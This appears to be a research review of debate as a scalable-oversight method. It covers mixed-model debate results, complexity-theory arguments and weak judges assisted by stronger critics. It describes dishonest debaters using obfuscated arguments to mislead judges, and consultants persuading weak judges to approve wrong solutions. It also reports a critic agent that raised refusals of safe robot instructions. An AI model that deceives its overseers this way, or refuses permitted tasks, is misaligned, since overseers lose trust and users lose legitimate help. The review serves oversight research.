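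The labels may slightly favour GPT-4o. When the first annotator's score was far from GPT-4o's or DeepSeek's, two more people reviewed the response without seeing the models' scores. They did not review responses where the first annotator's mistaken score happened to be close to both models' scores.

### When mixing models helps

In the etiquette debates, the two debaters were always different models. Mixing models can reduce the shared mistakes that limit a panel of copies of one model, but the weaker model may persuade the stronger one.

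Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, first tested five debate methods using one model per debate, across nine benchmarks and four models. No method significantly beat a single call prompted to think step by step in more than 14% of the 36 benchmark-model combinations. They then mixed two models within a debate, picking GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B at random each time an agent wrote. For all four methods they tried it with, mixing raised accuracy 2.7% to 8.2% above the average of the two unmixed debates.

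That average is an easy baseline to beat, because anyone can choose to run the better model. Compared with the better of the two unmixed debates, three of the four methods scored higher, by 2.4, 2.3 and 0.3 percentage points, and the fourth scored 1.7 points lower. The table shows results for the method with the 2.4-point gain, the round-robin format of Du and colleagues, with the benchmarks ordered by the gap between the two models.

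| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama-3.1-70B only | Gap | Mixed | Mixed against the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.7 | 81.9 | 1.2 | 83.3 | +1.4 |
| AGIEval (school and entrance exams) | 64.3 | 62.2 | 2.1 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.8 | 92.9 | 2.1 | 92.1 | −0.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 68.1 | 63.4 | 4.7 | 75.8 | +7.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 62.8 | 57.1 | 5.7 | 65.0 | +2.2 |
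| GSM8K | 94.9 | 88.3 | 6.6 | 94.6 | −0.3 |
| MMLU | 74.7 | 84.6 | 9.9 | 83.5 | −1.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 56.9 | 41.4 | 15.5 | 54.7 | −2.2 |
| MATH | 75.4 | 57.3 | 18.1 | 71.1 | −4.3 |

When the two models scored within six points of each other, the mixture beat both on four benchmarks out of five. When the gap was larger, the mixture always scored below the better model. Nine benchmarks and one pair of models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. Two equally good models that fail on different questions can correct each other, while a much weaker model can correct fewer of its partner's mistakes and introduces more of its own.

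Even the best mixture did not clearly beat the better model working alone. The mixture averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, while GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0% in one call with step-by-step reasoning. On the seven benchmarks where voting is possible, a majority vote among GPT-4o-mini's own answers averaged 80.4%, compared with 80.0% for the mixture. However, the mixed agents were not told to reason step by step, and Zhang and colleagues report that adding this instruction improved mixed debates too.

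### When a weaker agent does harm

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) combined models that differed much more in ability. Alone, GPT-4o-mini answered 82.6% of MMLU questions correctly, Llama-3.1-8B 55.6% and Mistral-7B 34.0%. Three agents answered, debated for two rounds and voted. The table shows the accuracy of the vote before and after the debate, in per cent. Most figures have a standard error of one to three percentage points.

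| Agents | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| Two Llama, one GPT-4o-mini | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |

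Three copies of Llama did worse after debating, and replacing one of them with Mistral roughly doubled the loss. Replacing one with GPT-4o-mini instead turned the loss into a gain on two of the three benchmarks. But that panel still did worse than GPT-4o-mini alone, by less than half a point on GSM8K and by 10 to 15 points on the other two benchmarks.

A vote limits how much harm a weak agent can do. Suppose a question has two options, two agents are each right with probability p and a third with probability q, all independently. Their majority is right with probability

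p + p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

If two strong agents are each right 80% of the time and a weak agent 40%, with independent errors, their majority vote is right 76.8% of the time, slightly less often than one strong agent. The harm can be even smaller when questions have more answer options, because the weak agent's mistakes are less likely to match another agent's. Adding Mistral left the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini's initial vote on MMLU essentially unchanged, at 82.8%. In a debate, the weak agent can also change the other agents' votes.

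Wynn and colleagues found that agents gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, and that they gave up right answers most often when no other agent agreed with them. Telling the agents that they would score points only for correct answers did not reliably help. Accuracy can fall sharply even when the models have similar ability. In one of the etiquette pairs, Yi-1.5 fell from 70.7% to 54.8% after exchanging comments with Aya-23, which scored 65.8% alone.

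How the panel settles disagreements also matters. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) mixed Qwen3-32B with Llama-3.3-70B, which is larger but scored 3.6 points lower on MMLU-Pro.

| Panel on MMLU-Pro | No judge | Qwen3-32B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.6 | 71.1 |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 65.8 | 72.3 |
| Three Qwen | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 73.0 | 74.2 |

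A single Qwen call scored 66.5%. The mixed pair gained nothing until a judge could choose between its answers, because two agents that still disagree have no majority. Adding the judge or a third agent changed the result by several points, while mixing the models never changed it by more than 1.4 points. On CommonsenseQA, the mixed pair without a judge scored 81.0%, while Qwen alone scored 85.5%. Yao and colleagues tried 81 combinations of prompts that made the two agents more or less agreeable, and the best reached only 82.1%.

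### Which role needs the stronger model

Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether the debaters or the judge should get the stronger model when only one role can have it. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) found that the debaters' strength matters more than the judge's. Its main task was translating Chinese sentences whose literal translation is wrong. For example, one sentence literally says that an army ate up an enemy division, but means that the army destroyed it. One debater proposes a translation, the other disagrees and offers its own, and a judge picks the result or asks for another round.

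The study is also an early example of weaker models beating a stronger one through debate. Professional translators rated the output from 1 to 5. The scores for models working alone are averages across the test's three kinds of sentence, weighted by the number of sentences of each kind.

| Debaters | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B alone | – | 3.11 |
| Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-13B | 3.20 |
| Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 | 3.25 |
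| GPT-3.5 alone | – | 3.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna-13B | 3.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 3.69 |
| GPT-4 alone | – | 3.59 |

GPT-3.5 with debate beat GPT-4 mainly on sentences with ambiguous words (3.78 against 3.41), and barely on the rest. On arithmetic puzzles designed to mislead, GPT-4 alone did better, scoring 51%. Debate raised GPT-3.5's score on these puzzles from 26% to 37%, while a majority vote raised it to 29.5%.

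Replacing Vicuna with GPT-3.5 as the debaters raised the translation score by 0.27 or 0.44, depending on the judge. Replacing Vicuna as the judge raised it by only 0.05 or 0.22, depending on the debaters. Most of the gain from changing the debaters came from GPT-3.5 being a better translator than Vicuna. Debates between GPT-3.5 debaters scored 0.05 higher than GPT-3.5 alone with a Vicuna judge and 0.27 higher with a GPT-3.5 judge. Translation quality therefore depended mostly on the debaters, although the judge determined how much the debate improved it.

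Liang and colleagues also warn that a judge prefers debaters that run on its own model. When GPT-4 judged debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, it chose GPT-4's answer 256 times and GPT-3.5's 129 times. But GPT-4 is the better translator, so the count doesn't distinguish favouritism from good judgment.

Wang, Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *MADRA*, reach the opposite conclusion. Their system decides whether a household robot should refuse an instruction as dangerous, such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. Three debaters give their views, and a "critical agent" scores each argument for logic, evidence, clarity and the risks it identifies. The debaters read the scores and revise their views until they agree or a majority vote decides. According to the paper, the critical agent needs the stronger model because "evaluation requires higher cognitive capability than generation". But in the discussion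 section, they defend the critical agent by arguing that "verification is cognitively simpler than generation".

The results don't consistently support the first claim. The next table compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini as the critical agent. Each figure is the average of the share of safe instructions accepted and the share of dangerous ones refused, calculated from the published rates.

| Debaters | Test | GPT-3.5 as critical agent | GPT-4o-mini as critical agent |
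|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, Qwen | SafeAgentBench | 89.5 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, Qwen | SafeAware-VH | 90.7 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek, Llama 3, Qwen | SafeAgentBench | 88.8 | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek, Llama 3, Qwen | SafeAware-VH | 82.0 | 89.5 |

The stronger critical agent did better in only one of the four comparisons, but it raised refusals of safe instructions in all four. In the first row, refusals of dangerous instructions rose from 90.6% to 96.6%, while refusals of safe ones rose from 11.6% to 29.3%. The ability to tell the two apart, measured by d′, barely changed (2.5 with GPT-3.5 and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini), so the stronger agent mostly lowered the threshold for refusing.

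The tasks explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. A sentence can be translated in many ways, and a judge can only choose from what the debaters propose, so weak debaters limit the result however good the judge is. In the robot task, an instruction is either safe or dangerous, so three debaters will often propose both answers. The difficulty is in weighing their reasons, and a good evaluator can help more with that. The evaluators' roles also differ, because the translation judge picks the answer, whereas Wang and colleagues' critical agent can only influence debaters who then decide for themselves.

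Another drawback of using a strong judge with weak debaters is that the judge can do better at the task alone. GPT-3.5 scored 3.25 when it judged Vicuna's translations and 3.42 when it translated by itself. Similarly, Gemma-2-27B usually did better on the etiquette stories when it answered them itself than when it settled other models' disagreements.

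## The complexity argument for a judge weaker than the debaters

Irving and colleagues considered a judge that is weaker than the debaters and can neither find the answer nor check it without help. They used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them, to argue that such a judge can use debate to settle questions far harder than it could solve alone.

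### From P to PSPACE

The argument replaces the human judge with a computer program and uses three classes of yes-or-no problems:

- *P* contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Deciding whether a number is prime is one of them.
- *NP* contains the problems where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes much longer. An example is whether any setting of 1,000 switches meets a long list of conditions. A setting that works is its own proof.
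- *PSPACE* contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

Each class includes the one before it, and most computer scientists believe that each is strictly larger.

A polynomial-time judge working alone can solve only problems in P. Adding one adviser extends this to NP, because the adviser can search for a switch setting that works and the judge only has to test it. But if the adviser says that no setting works, the judge has nothing to test.

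With two opposed debaters, the judge can also settle claims of the form "there is an x that works for every y". One debater proposes an x, and the other looks for a y that defeats it. Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every" to the claim. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, and both debaters always make the best available move, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE.

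### The game on a small formula

Take three variables, each either true or false, and the formula

(x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z).

Alice claims that there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z that makes the formula true. Bob denies it. Alice chooses x and z, and Bob chooses y.

1. Alice makes x true, so the first bracket is true whatever happens next.
2. Bob makes y true. The second bracket is now true, and the third will be true only if z is false.
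3. Alice makes z false.
4. The judge puts in the three values, finds that every bracket is true, and declares Alice the winner.

If Bob had made y false, Alice would have made z true and still won. Alice therefore has a winning strategy, which is what it means for the claim to be true. But Alice can still lose by playing badly. If she starts by making x false, Bob makes y false, the first bracket fails, and the judge rejects a true claim.

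The order of the moves matters. Suppose Alice claims instead that there are an x and a z that work for every y. Alice must now choose z before Bob chooses y. Bob can then always show that the claim is false by giving y the same value as z, which makes one of the last two brackets fail.

Without an opponent, Alice would have to prove the original claim by listing a reply to everything Bob might do, which here takes two replies. In a formula with 100 variables whose values Alice and Bob take turns choosing, Bob has 2^50 possible sequences of moves, or more than a quadrillion. The debate still takes only 100 moves, because Bob picks the sequence most dangerous for Alice. A computer can translate any PSPACE problem into a formula of this kind in polynomial time, which completes the proof.

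Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are below some limit. Suppose Alice says there are 26 below 100, when there are 25. Bob asks for the count in each half. Alice gives 15 below 50, which is correct, so she has to give 11 for the rest, where there are only 10. Bob picks the upper half, and Alice splits it again. After about seven halvings, Alice has to defend a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge can refute this by dividing 91 by 7, so Alice loses.

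### Why one adviser may not be enough

By the theorem IP = PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge can also settle every problem in PSPACE by asking a single untrusted adviser random questions, rather than only checking a proof the adviser provides. This seems to make the second debater unnecessary.

However, the theorem requires a full mathematical description of the computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem fails when the computation relies on a "black box", which gives answers but whose workings nobody can inspect. Human judgement is such a black box. For example, whether a contract clause is fair may depend on what a person would say about it. The PSPACE result for debate still holds in this setting.

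*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single adviser can be enough even when the computation uses a black box, if the computation is *robust*, meaning its result doesn't change when a small fraction of the black box's answers do. The judge can then check a random sample of those answers. Chen, Kalai and Xi prefer to avoid debate because it relies on two equally able models, one of which must be truthful.

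### A judge that sees six pixels

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen pixels. Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge then decided which of the two digits better fitted the revealed pixels. The debater arguing for the wrong digit could choose misleading pixels but not change their values.

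| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar not tied to one digit | Debate, both digits fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to a digit mattered a great deal, because otherwise it could change its answer to suit the pixels already revealed. The test with fixed digits was also fairly strict, because the honest debater had to win nine separate games, one against each wrong digit.

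The debate did much better than its judge, but it could not have done better than the honest debater, who was given the right answer. The judge lacked information, not computing power, so the experiment tested only part of the complexity argument. It also compared debate with random pixels, so part of the gain may come from choosing informative pixels, which doesn't require an opponent. The debaters were a search program rather than trained models. The program could consult the judge and try out 10,000 continuations before each move, which makes nearly optimal play possible in such a small game.

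### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only". The theorem assumes optimal play, a judge who makes no mistakes, and debaters with unlimited computing power.

Small mistakes add up over a debate. If the debater arguing for the correct answer has to make ten moves and finds a winning one 95% of the time, it completes the debate without a mistake only about 60% of the time. An equally fallible opponent may fail to exploit the mistake, but then the result depends partly on luck.

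The judge has a much easier job than the debaters, but the verdict depends on the judge doing it correctly. In the game above, misreading one bracket can reverse the verdict. A debater who knows the judge's weaknesses can also steer the argument toward them. Real judges are far from perfect. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debate made human judges more accurate but gave weaker language models no comparable gain in most settings.

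Wrong verdicts can do even more damage if the debaters have to learn from them. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) construct problems where the debaters need to make only d mistakes if every verdict is right, but k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. If d is 10, each wrong verdict adds on the order of ten mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where each label gives the learner the answer itself, k wrong labels need not add many more than k mistakes in the long run.

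Lechner and colleagues also object to the assumption of unlimited computing power. A winning strategy may exist that no model can find. They think that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone PSPACE problems, and that its advantage over people will come mostly from what it has learned about the world.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half contains the false count. A debater with limited computing power may know that the total is wrong without knowing where the error is. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update*. They ran into it when people debated physics questions before human judges.

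They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater claims it is prime and splits the argument into two steps: it has no factor below some number X, and it has none above X. The honest debater knows at least one step is false, but can't tell which without information about the factors that nobody can compute efficiently. The dishonest debater can go on splitting either step, and nearly every small claim the judge checks will be true.

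The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about an honest argument, claiming that it must contain a mistake that is hard to find. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that one debater calls sound and the other calls flawed. If an argument has 10,000 steps and one is false, checking a single step at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build one, a debater repeatedly picks a relevant claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After enough of these claims, a debater with a wrong answer has probably assumed several falsehoods, without knowing which, and can use them to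 support that answer.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater is limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers in *MA*, a version of NP in which the checker may use randomness. These are essentially the answers whose proof the debater could write out in full, so most of the theoretical gain from a second debater disappears.

### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras accept this restriction in return for a stronger guarantee. In their *doubly-efficient debate*, Alice writes out every step of the argument in a form that a person could check. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find a false step by going through the steps in order, so the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument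 is.

A second version accounts for disagreement among people. Suppose a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one study as flawed. Alice estimates that three quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob objects, the judge asks several people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. The number of people the judge must ask grows with the square of the final answer's sensitivity to small changes in such judgements.

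Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little a judge has to read. *Debate Query Complexity* is the smallest number of bits of the question and the debate that the judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict. Suppose a computation consists of m simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of each one, and Bob names one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name, which takes log₂ m bits, then the disputed result and its two inputs. The total is

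log₂ m + 3.

For about a million operations, that is 23 bits. No debate can do much better, because the judge needs at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the question.

The same method works for every problem in PSPACE, since Alice can write out the judge's own checking procedure and let Bob dispute one operation in it. The paper gives about 20 bits as the amount the judge must read for a million-bit question, whatever the problem. This figure is optimistic, because the procedure may take far more than a million operations. But even a trillion operations would need only 43 bits, so the judge's reading time is hardly a limit. The result still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

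Doubly-efficient debate solves this problem only for arguments short enough to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model's computation may be short even when the version a person could check is much too long to produce. Similarly, an expert can recognise an answer at once but need hundreds of pages to justify it to a layperson.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

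*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tries to handle longer arguments by no longer requiring Bob to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. Alice gains points if these support what Alice said about the earlier estimate, and loses points if they contradict it.
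4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with Bob's probability for it, until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points and she gains little. An obfuscated argument no longer helps Alice, because she has to know where Bob is wrong.

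The proof shows that Bob can manage this with computing power "comparable" to Alice's, but the bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion, so the guarantee is useful only if Alice splits each claim into very few subclaims. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one.

An honest Alice needs a *stable* argument, meaning that if every subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, for some small number ρ. For example, suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it. If two thirds do, at least a quarter of those would have to be wrong to reverse the result, so ρ is 4. If 50 out of 99 do, one wrong paper is enough, so ρ is 50. A mathematical proof with 1,000 essential steps has a ρ of 1,000. Alice may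 lose with such an argument even if it is correct.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method for the same class of problems, with a guarantee for every individual question. If Bob shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random according to calculated probabilities. When Alice falsely says that two thirds of the papers support a claim, a random choice among those papers exposes a lie at least a quarter of the time.

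If the argument has five levels, Bob follows the lie through every level with a probability of at least (1/4)^5, or one in 1,024. The debate therefore has to run several thousand times to catch a liar reliably. That is a lot of debates, but a search through every branch, with 99 papers at each level, would cover about 9.5 billion claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no method that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better than repeated debate.

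Bob wins here by checking a well-chosen random sample, much as the judge does with a single adviser in Chen, Kalai and Xi's protocol. So for stable arguments, much of the benefit comes from spot checks. Debate is more flexible because Alice can divide up the problem as the debate goes on, while the single-adviser protocol needs a description of the whole computation at the start.

### When one model plays every role

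If the same model plays Alice, Bob and the judge, the debaters are evenly matched, as the theory requires. But they can be stronger than the judge only by computing more or seeing more information, for instance by reasoning at length while the judge gives a short verdict.

Such a system may well do better than one short call. A model that can't count the primes below 10,000 in one short answer may be able to check whether a single number is prime. But Alice still has to produce the right count, and Bob has to know which half of a wrong count contains the error. If they do this by working through the numbers at length, the same model could have done that alone and given the answer. In principle, the model could even write both sides of the debate and the verdict in one long call.

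The theorem assumes that the debaters find the best moves and shows that a weak judge can then recognise the result. It does not show that debate makes the debaters more capable. Two copies of a weak Go program play a weak game, even if the judge counts the score accurately. According to Irving and colleagues, the limit in theory is the capacity of the models and our ability to train them. A better underlying model should raise that limit, because its copies will find better arguments and more of each other's errors.

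Bob can often correct a random mistake by Alice, but they are copies of the same model, so they share its consistent mistakes. If the model consistently classifies 91 as prime, Alice will count it, Bob won't challenge it, and the judge would accept it anyway.

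## Weak judges helped by stronger critics

The PSPACE argument assumes a judge that makes no mistakes, so only experiments can show whether debate helps a weak language model evaluate a stronger model's answers. The results of the main 2024 experiments depended on whether the judge could see the evidence.

Khan and colleagues tested debaters who had read a text that the judge could not see. The judge started near chance, and debate helped. Kenton and colleagues also tested mathematics, programming and logic problems, which the judge could see in full. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of those results, debate on these tasks offered little benefit over asking the judge directly. It could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

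These results are consistent if much of the benefit in the hidden-text debates came from the evidence the debaters supplied. Testing whether debate improves judgement therefore requires giving the judge the full text.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, ran a test of this kind.

1. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem.
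2. The same model, prompted as a critic, checks the solution and says whether it agrees, with reasons.
3. Proposer and critic exchange two rounds of speeches.
4. A weaker model from the same developer reads everything and rules on whether the solution is correct.

The critic may agree with the proposer, so neither has to defend a view it would not have chosen. In the comparison condition, a consultancy, the proposer also defends its own solution but faces no critic. This consultancy is therefore a fairer baseline than one with assigned answers.

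The programming task used 976 competition problems, with hidden tests to check solutions. The logic task used the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The table shows the share of problems that each model solved alone.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater alone | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% |
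| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% |

A judge that approved every solution would look fairly accurate, because most of the solutions are correct. Elasky and colleagues therefore use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". For "correct", F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the correct solutions the judge approved, FP the wrong ones it approved and FN the correct ones it rejected. A judge that approved all of Opus 4.6's grids would have an accuracy of about 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

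### Results for eight pairings

A June update to *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added competition mathematics for the three pairings that had done the programming task. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in four conditions. The judge reads only the solution in one condition and the solution with the critic's first assessment in another, with no speeches in either.

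| Task and debaters | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
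| Maths, gpt-oss-120B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight pairings. The exceptions were gpt-oss on code and the smaller Qwen pair on code and mathematics, where the differences could be due to chance.

The count drops to four if the baseline is the judge reading the solution alone. On mathematics, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.750 with the bare solution, 0.682 after a consultant had defended it, and 0.746 after a debate. Debate avoided the harm the consultant caused but did not improve on the bare solution. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts and found that consultants often persuaded the weaker judges to agree when they shouldn't have.

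Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one logic puzzle in eight, but debate raised its accuracy at judging Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions to 92%, from 76% when it saw only the solutions. Approving every solution would have been about 62% accurate.

Most of the improvement over consultancy came from rejecting more wrong solutions. Wrong approvals fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all verdicts with Gemini, from 27.7% to 18.5% with Opus, and from 16.0% to 8.7% with the larger Qwen pair on code. When Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, 21.0% of its verdicts were rejections of correct grids. Adding the proposer's explanation fixed this but made it approve too many wrong grids. Adding the critic as well removed much of that excess without bringing back the wrong rejections.

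### The two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The table covers the five pairings in the May paper. The critic's macro-F1 is calculated from the published counts of its right and wrong assessments. The last two columns show how often the judge did some checking of its own, such as tracing the program on an example, when its verdict was right. Each range covers two conditions.

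| Task and debaters | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1, solution only | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.90 | 0.72 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 98–100% | 100% |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

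Whether debate helped depended on how much better the critic was than the judge. The critic was 12 to 20 points better in the three pairings where debate helped, and no better or clearly worse in the two that gained nothing. Debaters in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage doesn't explain why only three improved.

In one programming problem, a judge used a critic's point to find a bug it had missed. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or to report that no such tree exists. The sum can never be less than 2n − 1, but the proposed program rejected a request only if s was below n. When the judge saw only the program, it traced the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, then approved it. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried a case neither debater had run, with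 three nodes and a requested sum of 3, and found that the program built a tree whose sum was 5.

The gpt-oss judge, by contrast, dismissed a valid objection with 99% confidence. The program printed 4 for the input 0, where the right answer was 1, and the critic named that input in its last speech. The judge rejected the objection after writing a table that wrongly gave the program a special rule for 0.

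The evidence for the critic's lead is stronger than the evidence for the judge's checking. A language model, Claude Opus, decided which verdicts involved real checking, and on the programming task it reviewed only about 20 transcripts for each kind of outcome. Nobody compared its labels with a person's. In all five pairings, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment can't show whether checking matters once the critic is better.

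The June update weakens the case for checking. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it got right, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's view, which a judge can do even when it appears to check. However, the questions that a critic gets wrong are probably harder, which would also lower the judge's score.

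### One critique does as well as a debate

Removing the speeches made no measurable difference in the pairings where debate helped in May. The judge gave the same verdict either way on 99.2% of questions with Gemini, 94.1% with Opus and 96.3% with the larger Qwen pair. On mathematics, both Qwen judges scored lower after the speeches than after the critique alone. The speeches roughly doubled token use, from about 43,000 to 90,000 tokens per puzzle with Gemini.

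The benefit in these experiments came from one message, whereas in the complexity argument debate gets its power from a long series of moves and replies. The experiments support giving a judge a capable critic, but they provide no evidence that the judge gains anything from the two sides answering each other.

The size of the gain also depended on how well the judge did without a critic. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and write its own test. With simpler instructions, Qwen3.5-35B's score after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774, and debate's lead on code fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. With Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, the lead was 3.3 points under the original instructions and 1.9 under the simpler ones, and the 1.9-point lead could be due to chance. The score after a full debate stayed between 0.833 and 0.847 throughout, so the lead shrank mainly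 because judges scored higher after consultancy.

Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant with its own solution to test whether extra computation explained the gain. This did not significantly help the larger Qwen pair and made the smaller pair worse. They did not try a majority vote among several verdicts from the same judge.

The results also depended on the choice of benchmark. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the judge approved 30% of failing programs when it saw only the program, and 90% with debate. Elasky and colleagues attributed this to the benchmark and later found faults in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for the dates from 1 to 10 January inclusive, but its test required nine dates instead of ten. They dropped this and several other benchmarks because of bad labels, and others because the models already solved nearly everything.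 These exclusions are reasonable, but the published gains come from the tasks left after this selection.

### Objections to the metric and the format

Julian Michael, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, raised two objections in the comments on the June update. One was that F1 rewards a judge for giving a balanced mix of verdicts. If half the answers are correct, a judge that approves half of them at random has an F1 of 0.5, while one that approves 90% at random can score as low as 0.18. Consultancy makes judges approve more, so debate could look better even if neither judge could tell right from wrong. (Michael's lower figure is for one kind of verdict. Averaged over both, as in macro-F1, it would be about 0.40.)

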